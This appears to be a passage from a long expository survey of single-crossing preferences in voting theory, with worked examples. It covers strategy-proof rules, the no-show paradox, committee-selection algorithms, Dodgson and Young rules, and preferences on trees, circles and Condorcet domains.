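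Saporiti and Tohmé's two-stage procedure avoids this problem. The voters elect one of themselves, and the winner chooses an alternative. The winner has no reason to choose anything except their own favourite, so the voters are in effect choosing among their actual favourites, which in the five-voter example are a and d. Everyone's preferences over these favourites are single-peaked, so if each voter names one of them and the median wins, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. Saporiti and Tohmé assume, however, that the voters know one another's preferences.

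Fewer rules are strategy-proof if voters may form any single-crossing profile, without a list fixed in advance. Saporiti and Tohmé report that the efficient strategy-proof rules that use only the voters' favourites have every phantom at one end or the other. Saporiti calls these rules positional dictators.

### Groups and shorter ballots

Saporiti and Tohmé proved that, under the median rule, no group of voters can benefit all its members by reporting false rankings. Saporiti later extended this result to every rule whose phantoms are placed on possible favourites.

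The median rule also remains strategy-proof, for individuals and groups, when only some of the alternatives are available, because deleting alternatives leaves the profile single-crossing. If a drops out of the five-voter example, d wins, and the first two voters, who prefer b, can't get it elected by lying. Voters therefore don't need to know which alternatives will be on the final ballot to decide whether to be honest. The winner can still change with the ballot, so someone who can remove a from it can influence the result even if everyone votes honestly.

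### Which strategy-proof rule is best?

If several rules are strategy-proof, we can choose among them by the voters' welfare. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) looks for the one with the highest expected total utility. In its model, preferences are single-crossing when voters are ordered by type, and every alternative is the favourite of some types. Preferences are therefore also single-peaked, and we can place the phantoms on any alternative.

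They show that a familiar voting procedure can replace the phantoms. The group votes on the alternatives one at a time, from lowest to highest, and adopts the first one that gets enough yes votes. The number required is n minus the number of phantoms at or below that alternative, so it never rises from one vote to the next. An honest voter votes no until their favourite comes up, and yes from then on. If everyone does this, the winner is the same as under the median rule with phantoms, and no voter can gain by deviating.

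Some tax laws similarly require more support for larger increases. Gershkov and colleagues mention that a simple majority of Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices. Larger increases of up to 5% need three-quarters of the votes, and anything above that needs a referendum.

The model allows 47,698,420 different rules for the German parliament's 1991 vote on the country's capital, when the parliament had 658 members and four options.

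In a smaller example, ten voters have independent types, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There are three alternatives, and utilities are linear in the type. Types below 0.2 prefer the lowest alternative, types from 0.2 to 0.6 the middle one, and types above 0.6 the highest. The best rule adopts the lowest alternative if at least eight voters prefer it. Otherwise, it adopts the middle one if at least four voters prefer either the lowest or the middle, and the highest if fewer than four do. This rule corresponds to two phantoms on the lowest alternative, four on the middle one and three on the highest.

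With linear utilities, total utility depends only on the average type. If exactly eight voters have types below 0.2, we expect those eight to average 0.1 and the other two to average 0.6. The expected average of all ten is then 0.2, the type that is indifferent between the lowest and middle alternatives. So the lowest alternative needs eight votes before adopting it no longer lowers expected total utility. The same calculation gives a threshold of four votes for the middle alternative.

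A rule that calculated the average from voters' reported types would do even better if everyone were honest, but voters would exaggerate their types. The optimal strategy-proof rule uses only what the votes reveal about the average. In a large electorate with independent types, this is enough to choose the alternative with the highest total utility almost every time.

Gershkov and colleagues also consider decisions on which richer voters want higher levels. Average income is above median income, so the total-utility standard favours a higher level than the median voter wants. They calculate that, with the income inequality typical of Western democracies, requiring about two-thirds of the votes to stop at a given level would be close to optimal. As in the earlier example with three tax rates, the total-utility standard gives more weight to voters with more at stake, who may be the richest.

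### Gaining by staying home

Other voting rules can still reward dishonesty in single-crossing elections. Take eleven voters in this order:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | abc |
| 5 and 6 | bac |
| 7 | bca |
| 8 to 11 | cba |

Under instant runoff voting, also known as the single transferable vote when there is one winner, b has three first places and is eliminated first. Alternative a then beats c by 6 votes to 5. If two of the voters with the ranking cba falsely report bca, c is eliminated instead and b beats a by 7 votes to 4. These two voters then get their second choice instead of their last.

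The two voters can also gain by not voting. Without them, a has four first places, b has three and c has two. Once c is eliminated, b beats a by 5 votes to 4. This is an example of the group no-show paradox, in which some voters get a result they all prefer by not voting.

Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, proves that Condorcet rules avoid this paradox in single-crossing elections, as earlier work had shown for single-peaked ones. Suppose a wins, and a group that prefers b to a stays home. Then b loses votes against a, and a loses none, so a now beats b. The remaining profile is still single-crossing, so at least one alternative is unbeaten, and a Condorcet rule elects an unbeaten alternative rather than b.

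To see how often the paradox can occur under the single transferable vote, Mohsin simulated elections and checked whether any group could gain by staying home. With 100 voters, the shares of elections in which this was possible were:

| Alternatives | Single-crossing | Single-peaked, each alternative equally likely to be a peak | Single-peaked, each permitted ranking equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
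| 3 | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% | 11% |
| 7 | 12% | 88% | 45% |
| 9 | 18% | 95% | 66% |
| 10 | 20% | 97% | 45% |

The paradox is less common in the single-crossing elections, partly because one alternative is often first in more than half of the rankings on a complete list. This is true of half of the lists with four alternatives and 40% of those with five. For example, d is first in four of the seven rankings listed above. If voters are spread evenly over such a list, a majority rank that alternative first, and voters who oppose it only increase its share by staying home.

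The large gap between the two single-peaked columns shows how strongly the results depend on where the voters are. The first sampling method puts more voters at the two ends of the axis, and those voters are the most likely to change the winner by staying home.

A group could take advantage of the paradox without knowing exactly how everyone else will vote. Mohsin also simulated elections with five evenly spaced alternatives, a to e, and voters at random positions on the same line. When three voters with the ranking bacde stayed home, they got a better result in 14% of the elections, a worse one in about 1%, and the same result in the rest.

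## Does the ordering help to choose committees and compute winners?

Most voting rules only require counting, but some attractive ones define the winner as the best of a huge number of possibilities, often when voters elect a committee. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 members from 100 candidates, and for several rules nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best choice. Elkind and colleagues quote a 1989 warning by John Bartholdi and two co-authors that under such a rule "a candidate's mandate might have expired before it was ever recognized". In a single-crossing election, a computer can sometimes find the best committee by working along the line of voters instead of searching through every committee.

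### The Chamberlin–Courant rule

In 1983, John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed a rule for choosing a committee of at most k members on which every voter has somebody they rank highly. Each voter's representative is the committee member they like best. In the version with Borda scores, a voter's dissatisfaction is the number of candidates they rank above their representative, and the committee with the lowest total dissatisfaction wins. Other versions measure dissatisfaction differently, or minimise the dissatisfaction of the worst-off voter instead of the total. *Proportional Representation under Single-Crossing Preferences Revisited* (Constantinescu and Elkind, 2020) mentions uses of the rule ranging from student assemblies to the choice of films on a plane.

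If voters may hold any rankings, finding the winning committee is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The five-voter example with k = 2 is easy, because only a and d are anyone's first choice:

| Voter | Ranking | Representative on {a, d} | Representative on {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcd | a | b |
| 2 | abdc | a | b |
| 3 | adbc | a | b |
| 4 | dacb | d | c |
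| 5 | dcba | d | c |

The committee {a, d} wins with a total of 0, while {b, c} has a total of 7. On both committees, each member represents an unbroken block of voters.

For every committee in a single-crossing election, if two voters like the same member best, so does every voter between them. This follows from the interval choice property in the income models.

The blocks also follow the order of the first voter's ranking. If the first voter prefers a to b, a's block comes before b's, because once some voter prefers b to a, all later voters do too.

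### From blocks to an algorithm

*The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (Skowron, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2018) uses these facts to find the best committee by dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and builds larger solutions from them.

Number the candidates as in the first voter's ranking. Let A(i, j, t) be the lowest total dissatisfaction of the first i voters with a committee of at most t members, all from the first j candidates. If candidate j is not on the best such committee, this total equals A(i, j−1, t). Otherwise j represents the last block of these voters, say from voter h+1 to voter i, and the total is

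A(h, j−1, t−1) + the dissatisfaction of voters h+1 to i with candidate j.

The computer tries every h and keeps the smallest result.

Take the seven voters abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad, cbda, cdba and dcba, with k = 2. If c represents the last block, the other member is a or b, and the possibilities are:

| Voters with c | Best member for the rest | Dissatisfaction of the rest | Dissatisfaction with c | Total |
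|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | a | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 7 | a or b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 | b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 to 7 | b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 and 7 | b | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | b | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The lowest total is 4 if d represents the last block and 6 if b does, so {b, c} wins with a total of 2.

This method takes time proportional to n²mk. Constantinescu and Elkind reduce this to nmk with an algorithm that goes along the line one voter at a time, and either keeps the current representative or switches to a later candidate. It therefore doesn't have to try every possible starting point for a block. With 1,000 voters, 100 candidates and 10 seats, it takes about a million steps instead of a billion.

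For large committees, they treat the choice of blocks as a search for the path of lowest total weight along the line. Each step covers one block, and its weight is the block's total dissatisfaction with the best single candidate for it. In a single-crossing election, swapping the right-hand ends of two overlapping blocks, so that one contains the other, never lowers their total weight. In the seven-voter example, voters 2 to 5 have weight 2 and voters 3 to 6 have weight 1, for a total of 3. After the swap, voters 2 to 6 have weight 3 and voters 3 to 5 have weight 1, for a total of 4. Fast algorithms already existed for finding paths whose weights have this property. With Borda scores, these algorithms find the best committee in time proportional to nm log(nm), which is only slightly longer than it takes to read the ballots.

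The approach also works for some elections that are not fully single-crossing. Suppose the candidates belong to small parties, every voter ranks the members of each party next to one another, and only the preferences between parties are single-crossing. Skowron and colleagues show that the running time then grows exponentially only with the size of the largest party. Elkind and colleagues cite algorithms for profiles that become single-crossing after a few deletions, but they also cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard again if each pair of candidates may switch order up to three times.

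### Monroe's rule

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, some members may represent many more voters than others. Elkind and colleagues give an example with ten voters and six seats, in which five voters rank *a* first and the other five each have a different favourite, *b* to *f*. The committee {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*} gives everyone their favourite, but *a* represents five voters and each of the others only one. The five voters who like *a* best might reasonably want half the seats. Chamberlin and Courant suggested giving members who represent more voters more votes within the committee. Burt Monroe proposed in 1995 that every member should represent the same number of voters, up to rounding.

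The committee {a, d} in the five-voter example also wins under Monroe's rule, because its blocks of three and two are as equal as possible. But in other elections the best assignment may not consist of blocks. Suppose four voters, in this order, have the rankings

abcd, acbd, acbd, adcb

and we want a committee of two. Everyone likes a best, but under Monroe's rule a can represent only two of them. The best committee is {a, c}, with c representing the two voters in the middle, who rank it second. The total is 2. If each member had to represent neighbouring voters, c would have to represent one of the end voters, who rank it third, and the total would be 3. No other committee does better than 3 either.

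Skowron and colleagues prove that Monroe's rule with Borda scores remains NP-hard in single-crossing elections by embedding any election in a single-crossing one. They surround each original candidate with many extra candidates. To lower an original candidate by two places from one voter to the next, they move two extra candidates ahead of it. To raise it again, they move two different extra candidates behind it. No pair of candidates switches order twice, yet the original candidate's rank can go up and down as the original election requires.

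To keep the extra candidates from representing the original voters, Skowron and colleagues add voters who rank those candidates near the top. Under Monroe's rule, each candidate can represent only a fixed number of voters, so the added voters fill the extra candidates' capacity and the original voters must be represented by the original candidates. A fast method for single-crossing elections would therefore solve the problem for all elections.

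The version of Monroe's rule that minimises the dissatisfaction of the worst-off voter is easier to compute if every candidate is some voter's first choice. There is then always an optimal assignment in which each committee member represents a consecutive block of voters, and Skowron and colleagues give an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time. Such elections are also single-peaked, so an earlier algorithm for single-peaked elections works too, but it is slower.

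Single-peakedness also makes the Chamberlin–Courant rule easy to compute, because an algorithm can build the committee along the axis of candidates. But the voters a member represents need not be neighbours when we sort all voters by their peaks. Suppose ten voters rank the candidates abcd, one ranks them bcda, one cbad and ten dcba. The best committee of two is {a, d}. In order of the voters' peaks, a represents the first ten voters, d the eleventh, a the twelfth and d the last ten.

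### Dodgson's and Young's rules

Electing a single winner can also be hard. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule that elects the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner. Closeness is measured by the candidate's Dodgson score, the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates in the voters' rankings that would make that candidate the Condorcet winner. Young's rule, from 1977, instead uses the smallest number of voters we would have to delete to make the candidate a weak Condorcet winner.

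In a single-crossing election with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite needs no changes, so it wins under both Dodgson's and Young's rules. With an even number, the two rules can give different results. If voter 3 leaves the five-voter example, the remaining rankings are abcd, abdc, dacb and dcba. Candidates a and d are both unbeaten, so they tie under Young's rule. Under Dodgson's rule, a wins because it only has to overtake d in one ranking, while d has to overtake both b and a.

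*Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2018) compares the difficulty of finding a winner with that of computing a given candidate's score. Dodgson winners are easy to find in single-crossing elections, but it is not known whether the losing candidates' scores are easy to compute. We would need those scores to rank all the candidates.

All the tasks in this table are hard if voters may hold any rankings:

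| Task | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin–Courant committee | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Monroe committee, lowest total, Borda scores | Open in 2022 | NP-hard |
| Monroe committee, best for the worst-off voter | Polynomial time | Open in 2022, polynomial time if minimally rich |
| Dodgson winner | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Dodgson score of any candidate | Polynomial time | Open in 2022 |
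| Young winner and scores | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Nobody appears to have settled the questions about Monroe's rule with Borda scores or Dodgson scores since Elkind and colleagues listed them. They also asked how hard it is for three or more voters to manipulate the Borda rule together in a single-peaked election. More than a decade later, *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) still describes this problem as open.

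### Changing the result

The voter ordering also helps people who want to influence an election. Suppose an organiser wants to make a particular candidate the Condorcet winner by excluding as few voters as possible. This problem is NP-hard with unrestricted preferences, but in a single-crossing election, excluding voters affects the winner only by changing who is in the middle.

If n is odd, the organiser can make voter j the middle voter by excluding |n + 1 − 2j| voters from the longer side. The organiser only needs to calculate this number for each voter who ranks the chosen candidate first, then pick the smallest result. In the five-voter example, d wins if the organiser excludes two of the first three voters, which puts voter 4 in the middle. Candidates b and c can't win this way, because no voter ranks them first.

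Elkind and colleagues report that Krzysztof Magiera and Piotr Faliszewski studied adding and deleting voters and candidates, under plurality rule and under a rule that elects only Condorcet winners. For several of these problems, which are NP-hard in general, they found polynomial-time methods for single-crossing elections. There are similar results for bribery, in which somebody pays voters to change their rankings. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) cites another such result for plurality elections in which each party has to choose a nominee.

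Some researchers had hoped that NP-hardness would protect elections from such interference, so a fast algorithm is unwelcome here. That protection was uncertain anyway, because an NP-hard problem can still be easy in most cases that arise in practice.

### Summarising an election in a few rankings

Kemeny's rule summarises the voters' rankings with the single ranking that has the smallest total swap distance to them. If voters disagree a lot, we may want k rankings instead, chosen to minimise the sum of each voter's distance to the nearest one.

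In a single-crossing election, we can take all k rankings from the voters, since the best summary of any group is the ranking of its middle voter. In the five-voter example, the best single ranking has a total distance of 9. Using abdc for the first three voters and dacb for the last two reduces the total to 4.

*Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) shows that choosing k of the voters' rankings to represent all the voters is a Chamberlin–Courant problem in which the rankings are the candidates. Each voter prefers rankings closer to their own, so these preferences are single-peaked along the line of voters, and the fast algorithms for single-peaked elections apply.

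A small total distance doesn't guarantee that the summary treats groups in proportion to their size. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* studies several proportionality requirements. Pairwise proportionality requires that if at least t·n/k of the n voters prefer x to y, then at least t of the k chosen rankings also put x above y. Sometimes no set of k rankings satisfies this, even if the rankings need not belong to any voter. The paper gives an example with four voters, 24 candidates and k = 2. An exhaustive search found no such example for four voters and k = 2 with seven or fewer candidates.

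In a single-crossing election, we can always achieve pairwise proportionality by choosing evenly spaced voters, at places n/k, 2n/k and so on up to n, rounding up where necessary. With seven voters and k = 3, these are voters 3, 5 and 7. This works because the voters who prefer x to y form an unbroken block, and a block of at least t·n/k voters contains at least t of the chosen ones. The same choice protects groups of voters who put the same set of candidates at the top, because these groups form blocks too.

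However, evenly spaced voters may not preserve the positions of individual candidates. Positional proportionality requires that, for every r, if at least t·n/k voters rank a candidate in their top r, then at least t of the chosen rankings also place that candidate in the top r. These voters need not form a block. In the five-voter example, only voters 1, 4 and 5 rank c in their top three. The paper gives a single-crossing election with four voters and 14 candidates in which no two of the voters' own rankings achieve positional proportionality. We can always achieve it, in any election, if we may write new rankings instead of choosing from the voters' own.

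Avramidis and colleagues choose committees by lottery, using evenly spaced points along an order of the candidates rather than the voters. Each candidate gets a segment of a line whose length equals their intended chance of election. The lottery places k points one unit apart, starting at a random position, and elects the candidates whose segments contain a point. The fairness guarantees depend on antichain single-peakedness, so they don't extend to all single-crossing elections.

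### Fairness over repeated votes

The order of the voters can also help us check whether a series of decisions treats groups fairly. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) studies elections with one winner in each round, where voters' rankings may change between rounds. One of its examples is the training of language models, where people who disagree rank the possible responses to each prompt.

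Suppose a quarter of the voters agree on an acceptable candidate in each of twelve rounds. Proportionality then requires that in at least three rounds, at least one of these voters finds the winner acceptable. Rankings don't show which candidates a voter finds acceptable, so the strictest version must hold no matter where each voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates in each round. For a group that agrees in every round, a round then counts as unrepresented exactly when there is a candidate all its members prefer to the winner, because they might all accept that candidate and none of them accept the winner.

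With n voters, there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to check, but a common voter order reduces these to the n(n+1)/2 blocks of consecutive voters. If the two outermost members of a group both prefer x to the winner, so does everyone between them. Adding all the voters between them therefore leaves the group unrepresented in the same rounds and increases its fair share, so checking the blocks is enough. Hazon and colleagues show that the check also takes polynomial time for groups that agree in only some rounds.

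This depends on having the same voter order in every round. If each round is single-crossing but the order changes, the check is coNP-complete, even with three candidates of whom only two are ever ranked first. We can quickly confirm that a particular group has been treated unfairly, but nobody knows a fast way to show that no such group exists.

Producing a fair series of decisions can be easier than checking one. Hazon and colleagues give a polynomial-time rule that meets the strictest fairness requirement for groups that agree in every round, whenever preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing. The rule requires the number of rounds in advance, but not the future rankings. They prove that no rule can always meet the requirement if the number of rounds is unknown, using an example with 15 voters and 15 candidates on a line, where every voter prefers nearer candidates and the rankings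 never change.

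## What if the voters do not fit on one line?

When voters differ in more than one way, it may be impossible to place them all on one line. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2014), in *The single-crossing property on a tree*, give the example of a state that subsidises families with children. Among voters with the same number of children, the poorer ones want higher taxes, and among voters with the same income, those with more children do. We can try to connect such voters in a network instead. Some of the earlier results need only that voters who agree about a pair of alternatives form a connected part of the network, while others require a line.

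### Voters on a tree

A tree is a network with exactly one path between any two points, so it can have branches but no loops. A profile is single-crossing on a tree if its voters can be arranged as the points of a tree so that, for every pair of alternatives, cutting at most one link separates the supporters of one from those of the other. On a line, which is a tree without branches, this is the usual single-crossing condition.

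The standard example has four voters with the rankings acbd, abcd, abdc and bacd. We put abcd at the centre and link it to each of the others.

| Link | Pair that switches |
|---|---|
| abcd to acbd | b, c |
| abcd to abdc | c, d |
| abcd to bacd | a, b |

All four voters agree about the other three pairs. The voters do not fit on one line, because each outer voter disagrees with both other outer voters about some pair.

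The number of alternatives limits how much a tree can branch. A neighbour with a different ranking must reverse at least one pair of alternatives adjacent in the central voter's ranking. Two neighbours can't reverse the same pair, because we would then have to cut two links to separate the voters who disagree on it. A ranking of m alternatives has m − 1 adjacent pairs, so a voter can have at most m − 1 neighbours with different rankings. With three alternatives the limit is two, so the tree has no real branches. With four alternatives the limit is three, which the central voter in the four-voter example reaches.

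A tree can contain at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings, the same as a line. Each link between different rankings reverses the order of at least one pair of candidates, and no pair can be reversed on more than one link.

### A representative voter on a tree

If the voters fit on a tree and their number is odd, one of them is still a representative voter. Whenever x beats y, the voters who prefer x to y form a connected part of the tree. Each of these majorities contains more than half of the voters, so any two of them share a voter. When every two connected parts in a collection overlap, all the parts share a point of the tree, so some voter belongs to every majority, and that voter's ranking is the majority relation.

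If we root the tree at any point, each connected part has one point nearest the root, which we can call its top. The top farthest from the root, t, belongs to every part. Any other part shares some point v with the part whose top is t, and the path from v to the root passes through both t and the other part's top. The other part's top is no farther from the root than t, so t lies on the path from v to that top. The other part is connected, so it contains this whole path, including t.

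The representative voter is the one whose removal leaves no branch with more than half of the voters. If a second voter with the ranking acbd joins the example, the three branches around abcd contain two, one and one of the five voters, so the majority relation is abcd. If four of seven voters have the ranking acbd, the majority relation is acbd.

A profile that is single-crossing on a tree may stop being so when a voter leaves, which cannot happen on a line. If the voter at the centre of the example leaves, the remaining rankings are acbd, abdc and bacd. A tree with three points is a line, and we already know that no line works for these three. Their majority relation is still abcd, but no remaining voter holds that ranking. Clearwater and colleagues prove that a profile stays single-crossing on some tree after every deletion of voters only if it is single-crossing on a line.

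But deleting voters can't create a majority cycle. Suppose three voters on a tree had the rankings abc, bca and cab. The paths between them would meet at one voter. Whenever two of the three agreed on a pair of candidates, that voter would have to agree with them. The voter would then prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which is impossible.

*Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees* (Dey, 2018) studies profiles that have lost the property because voters are missing. Each such profile has a unique smallest set of rankings that restores the property when added. In the example, this set contains only abcd. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a profile is of this kind.

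### Alternatives on a tree

Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that single-peakedness also extends to trees, but it loses more than single-crossing does. The alternatives are the points of the tree, and each voter likes them less the further they lie along any path from the voter's favourite. Elkind and colleagues suggest this might suit a party system in which nobody can say whether an environmental party or a women's rights party is further left. The two parties can be on separate branches, and voters may rank them either way.

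With an odd number of voters, there is still a Condorcet winner. If we start at any alternative and keep moving to a neighbour that beats the current one, we eventually reach an alternative c that beats all its neighbours, because the tree has no loops. For any other alternative d, let x be c's neighbour on the path to d. A voter who prefers c to x must have a favourite on c's side of the link, because otherwise x would lie between the favourite and c. The path from that favourite to d then goes through c, so the voter also prefers c to d. More than half of the voters prefer c to x, so c beats d.

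The alternatives below the winner can form a cycle. Suppose a, b and c are each linked only to x, and three voters rank them xabc, xbca and xcab. Alternative x beats the others, but a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. There is no collective ranking and therefore no representative voter. Demange proved that any tree with a branching point allows such a cycle.

The tree in this example is a star, which restricts voters very little. They must rank the centre first or second, but can rank the others in any order. With ten alternatives, a star permits 725,760 rankings, compared with 512 on a line.

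Deleting x from the example leaves the Condorcet cycle, which isn't single-peaked on any tree. So deleting an alternative can destroy single-peakedness on a tree, though deleting a voter never does. Single-crossing on a tree can be lost when a voter is deleted, but never when an alternative is.

### Voters on a circle

The far left and the far right sometimes vote together against the centre. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections*, model this by placing voters on a circle, where the two extremes can be neighbours. For every pair of alternatives, the supporters of each form one unbroken arc. If we cut the circle open, we get a line along which the voters' preference between any two alternatives switches at most twice.

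That second switch removes every guarantee about majority rule. With three alternatives, all six rankings form such a circle, so every profile qualifies, including the Condorcet cycle.

With four alternatives, a circle can hold at most 12 of the 24 rankings, but the majority relation can still be anything. Consider this circle, in which the last ranking is next to the first:

abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbda, cdba, dcba, dcab, dacb, adcb, adbc, abdc

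Among these rankings, bcda and adbc agree that b is better than c and disagree about everything else. Adding one voter with each ranking therefore increases b's lead over c by two votes and leaves every other comparison unchanged. For any two alternatives, whichever we want to favor, the circle contains a pair of rankings that works in the same way. We can start from a single voter and add such pairs of voters until the majority relation has any pattern we like. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove this for any number of alternatives.

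Kemeny's rule is therefore NP-hard to compute when the voters are on a circle, just as it is in general. When they are on a line, the middle voter's ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

### Committees without a line

Choosing a committee depends less on the voters fitting on a line. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, when voters are on a line, each committee member represents a block of consecutive voters. When voters are on a tree, an algorithm has a similar starting point. Take any voter as the root, and let b be the committee member this voter likes least. For each other member a, the voters who prefer b to a, if there are any, form a branch that can be separated from the root by cutting one edge. Any two such branches are either nested or disjoint, so the voters who like b best, if there are any, make up one whole branch.

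Clearwater and colleagues used this fact in an algorithm that assigns one branch to b and then solves the problem for the remaining voters. Removing blocks from one end of a line can leave only n + 1 different sets of voters, counting the empty set, but removing branches from a star with the root at its centre can leave 2^(n−1), too many to go through one by one. Constantinescu and Elkind later pointed out a problem with the algorithm and replaced it with one that takes time proportional to nmk, as on a line.

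A polynomial-time algorithm still exists when the voters fit on a circle. If we cut the circle open into a line, each pair of candidates switches order at most twice along it. If members a and b represented four voters in the order a, b, a, b, and each voter preferred their own representative, the pair would have to switch three times. So at least one of these voters prefers the other member, and we can reassign that voter. Some best assignment therefore avoids this pattern, and an algorithm can build it from smaller stretches of voters. With three switches per pair the problem is NP-hard, so two is the most we can allow unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

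When the alternatives form the tree, finding the committee with the lowest total dissatisfaction is NP-hard. Only the version that minimises the dissatisfaction of the worst-off voter remains easy.

### A graph for every set of rankings without cycles

Lines and trees are special cases in Puppe and Slinko's general theory of Condorcet domains. A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle, however many voters hold each ranking. These are the value-restricted sets described earlier.

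A Condorcet domain is closed if, whenever an odd number of voters take their rankings from it, their majority relation also belongs to it. We can always add a missing majority relation without creating cycles. Suppose R is the majority relation of an odd number n of voters from the domain, and adding R would create a cycle because R ranks three alternatives zxy and the domain already contains rankings that order them xyz and yzx. Take the original n voters and add n voters with each of those two rankings. The added voters all prefer y to z, so y beats z. They split evenly on the other two pairs, so the original voters decide that z beats x and x beats y. The majority relation then has a cycle, which is impossible because all the voters' rankings were already in the domain.

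We draw the graph of a closed domain by linking two rankings if no other ranking in the domain lies between them. If three voters hold rankings from the domain, their majority relation is also in the domain and lies between each pair of their rankings. The graph is therefore a median graph, which means that for any three points, exactly one point lies on shortest paths between all three pairs. Lines, trees, squares and cubes are median graphs, but triangles and hexagons are not. Conversely, every finite median graph is the graph of some closed Condorcet domain.

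A domain is single-crossing exactly when its graph is a line. In a single-crossing domain, only neighbouring rankings have no other ranking between them, so only neighbours are linked and the graph is a line. Conversely, if the graph is a line, any ranking on the path between two others agrees with them wherever they agree with each other, so for any pair of alternatives, the supporters of each one form an unbroken block. By the same reasoning, a domain is single-crossing on a tree exactly when its graph is a tree.

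The rankings abcd, abdc, badc and bacd form a square. Moving along one pair of opposite sides swaps a and b, and moving along the other pair swaps c and d. This is the electorate in which income decides one comparison and age the other. Voters may also disagree about whether a and b both come before c and d or both come after them, as they might if the candidates were cities on two continents. There are then eight rankings, and the graph is a cube.

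Closed Condorcet domains of any shape allow many strategy-proof voting rules. Puppe and Slinko show that Saporiti's rules for single-crossing preferences are special cases of these rules.

### Which domains always have a representative voter?

Puppe and Slinko prove that only two kinds of domain guarantee a representative voter whenever an odd number of voters take their rankings from the domain: single-crossing domains, and closed Condorcet domains with four rankings whose graph is a square.

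The proof starts from the fact that a domain with this guarantee must be a closed Condorcet domain. If some ranking in it had three neighbours, we could take three voters, one holding each neighbouring ranking. Their majority relation would be the ranking in the middle, which none of them holds. So every ranking has at most two neighbours, and the graph is a line or a single loop. The only loop that is a median graph is the square.

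A square works because two majorities always overlap. If the four rankings are abcd, abdc, bacd and badc, the majority relation is always one of them, and at least one voter holds it. For example, if a majority prefers b to a and a majority prefers d to c, the majority relation is badc. Some voter belongs to both majorities, and that voter's ranking must be badc.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem about trees, which assumes a voter at every point. A domain only lists the rankings that voters may hold, so the centre of a tree may have no voter. Apart from the case of the square, a researcher who wants a representative voter without knowing which rankings voters will hold therefore has to assume single-crossing preferences.

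### Can a single-crossing set grow?

A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would allow a cycle. Sets whose graph is a tree with a branching point are never maximal. If two linked rankings differ by more than one swap, we can add a ranking between them, so suppose each link is a single swap. A ranking at a branching point then has at least three neighbours, each differing from it by a swap of a different adjacent pair. At least two of these pairs have no alternative in common, and we can add the ranking we get by making both swaps. In the four-voter example, these swaps are a with b and c with d, and adding badc turns part of the tree into a square.

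The same idea determines when a complete single-crossing list is maximal. Puppe and Slinko prove that it is maximal exactly when every two consecutive swaps share an alternative. If two consecutive swaps involve four different alternatives, we can add the ranking we get by making the later swap first. Any three alternatives include at most one of the two swapped pairs in full, so the new ranking puts them in an order that already occurs in the list, which can't create a cycle. If every two consecutive swaps do share an alternative, a theorem by Ádám Galambos and Victor Reiner implies that no ranking can be added without making a cycle possible.

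With three alternatives, any two pairs share an alternative, so every complete list is maximal. With four, there are 16 complete lists from abcd to dcba, and they fall into three groups.

| Number of lists | Example | What we can add | Rankings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, bdca, dbca, dcba | nothing | 7 |
| 4 | abcd, abdc, adbc, dabc, dacb, dcab, dcba | adcb | 8 |
| 8 | abcd, abdc, badc, bdac, dbac, dbca, dcba | bacd, bdca | 9 |

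Theorists had conjectured that no Condorcet domain could be larger than the single-peaked one. In 1980, Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush found a counterexample with nine rankings of four alternatives (Puppe and Slinko, *Condorcet Domains*, 2025).

Wu, Wu and Slinko (2021), in *A characterization of preference domains that are single-crossing and maximal Condorcet*, describe the single-crossing sets that can't grow. The first list in the table, which *A composition of Condorcet domains* (2024) calls a snake, is an example. First a moves down to the bottom, passing d last. Then d moves up to the top, passing b last, and finally b moves below c. The alternative passed last in one move is the one that moves next, so consecutive swaps always share an alternative. Alternating down and up in this way gives a maximal list for any number of alternatives.

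A maximal domain can be small. The four rankings adbc, bacd, cbda and dcab form a square, and adding any other ranking would allow a majority cycle. In *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*, Puppe and Slinko (2024) report 18 kinds of maximal domain with four alternatives and 688 with five.

They also conjectured that two large classes of maximal domains, the peak-pit domains described earlier and the connected domains, are the same. A domain is connected if we can get from any of its rankings to any other by swapping adjacent alternatives without leaving the domain. *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains* (2025) proves the conjecture. The maximal single-crossing lists belong to both classes.

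*Coxeter Condorcet domains* (2026) generalises complete single-crossing lists from rankings to Coxeter groups, a family of symmetry groups that includes the ways of rearranging any number of items. It proves that the generalised lists are still Condorcet domains.
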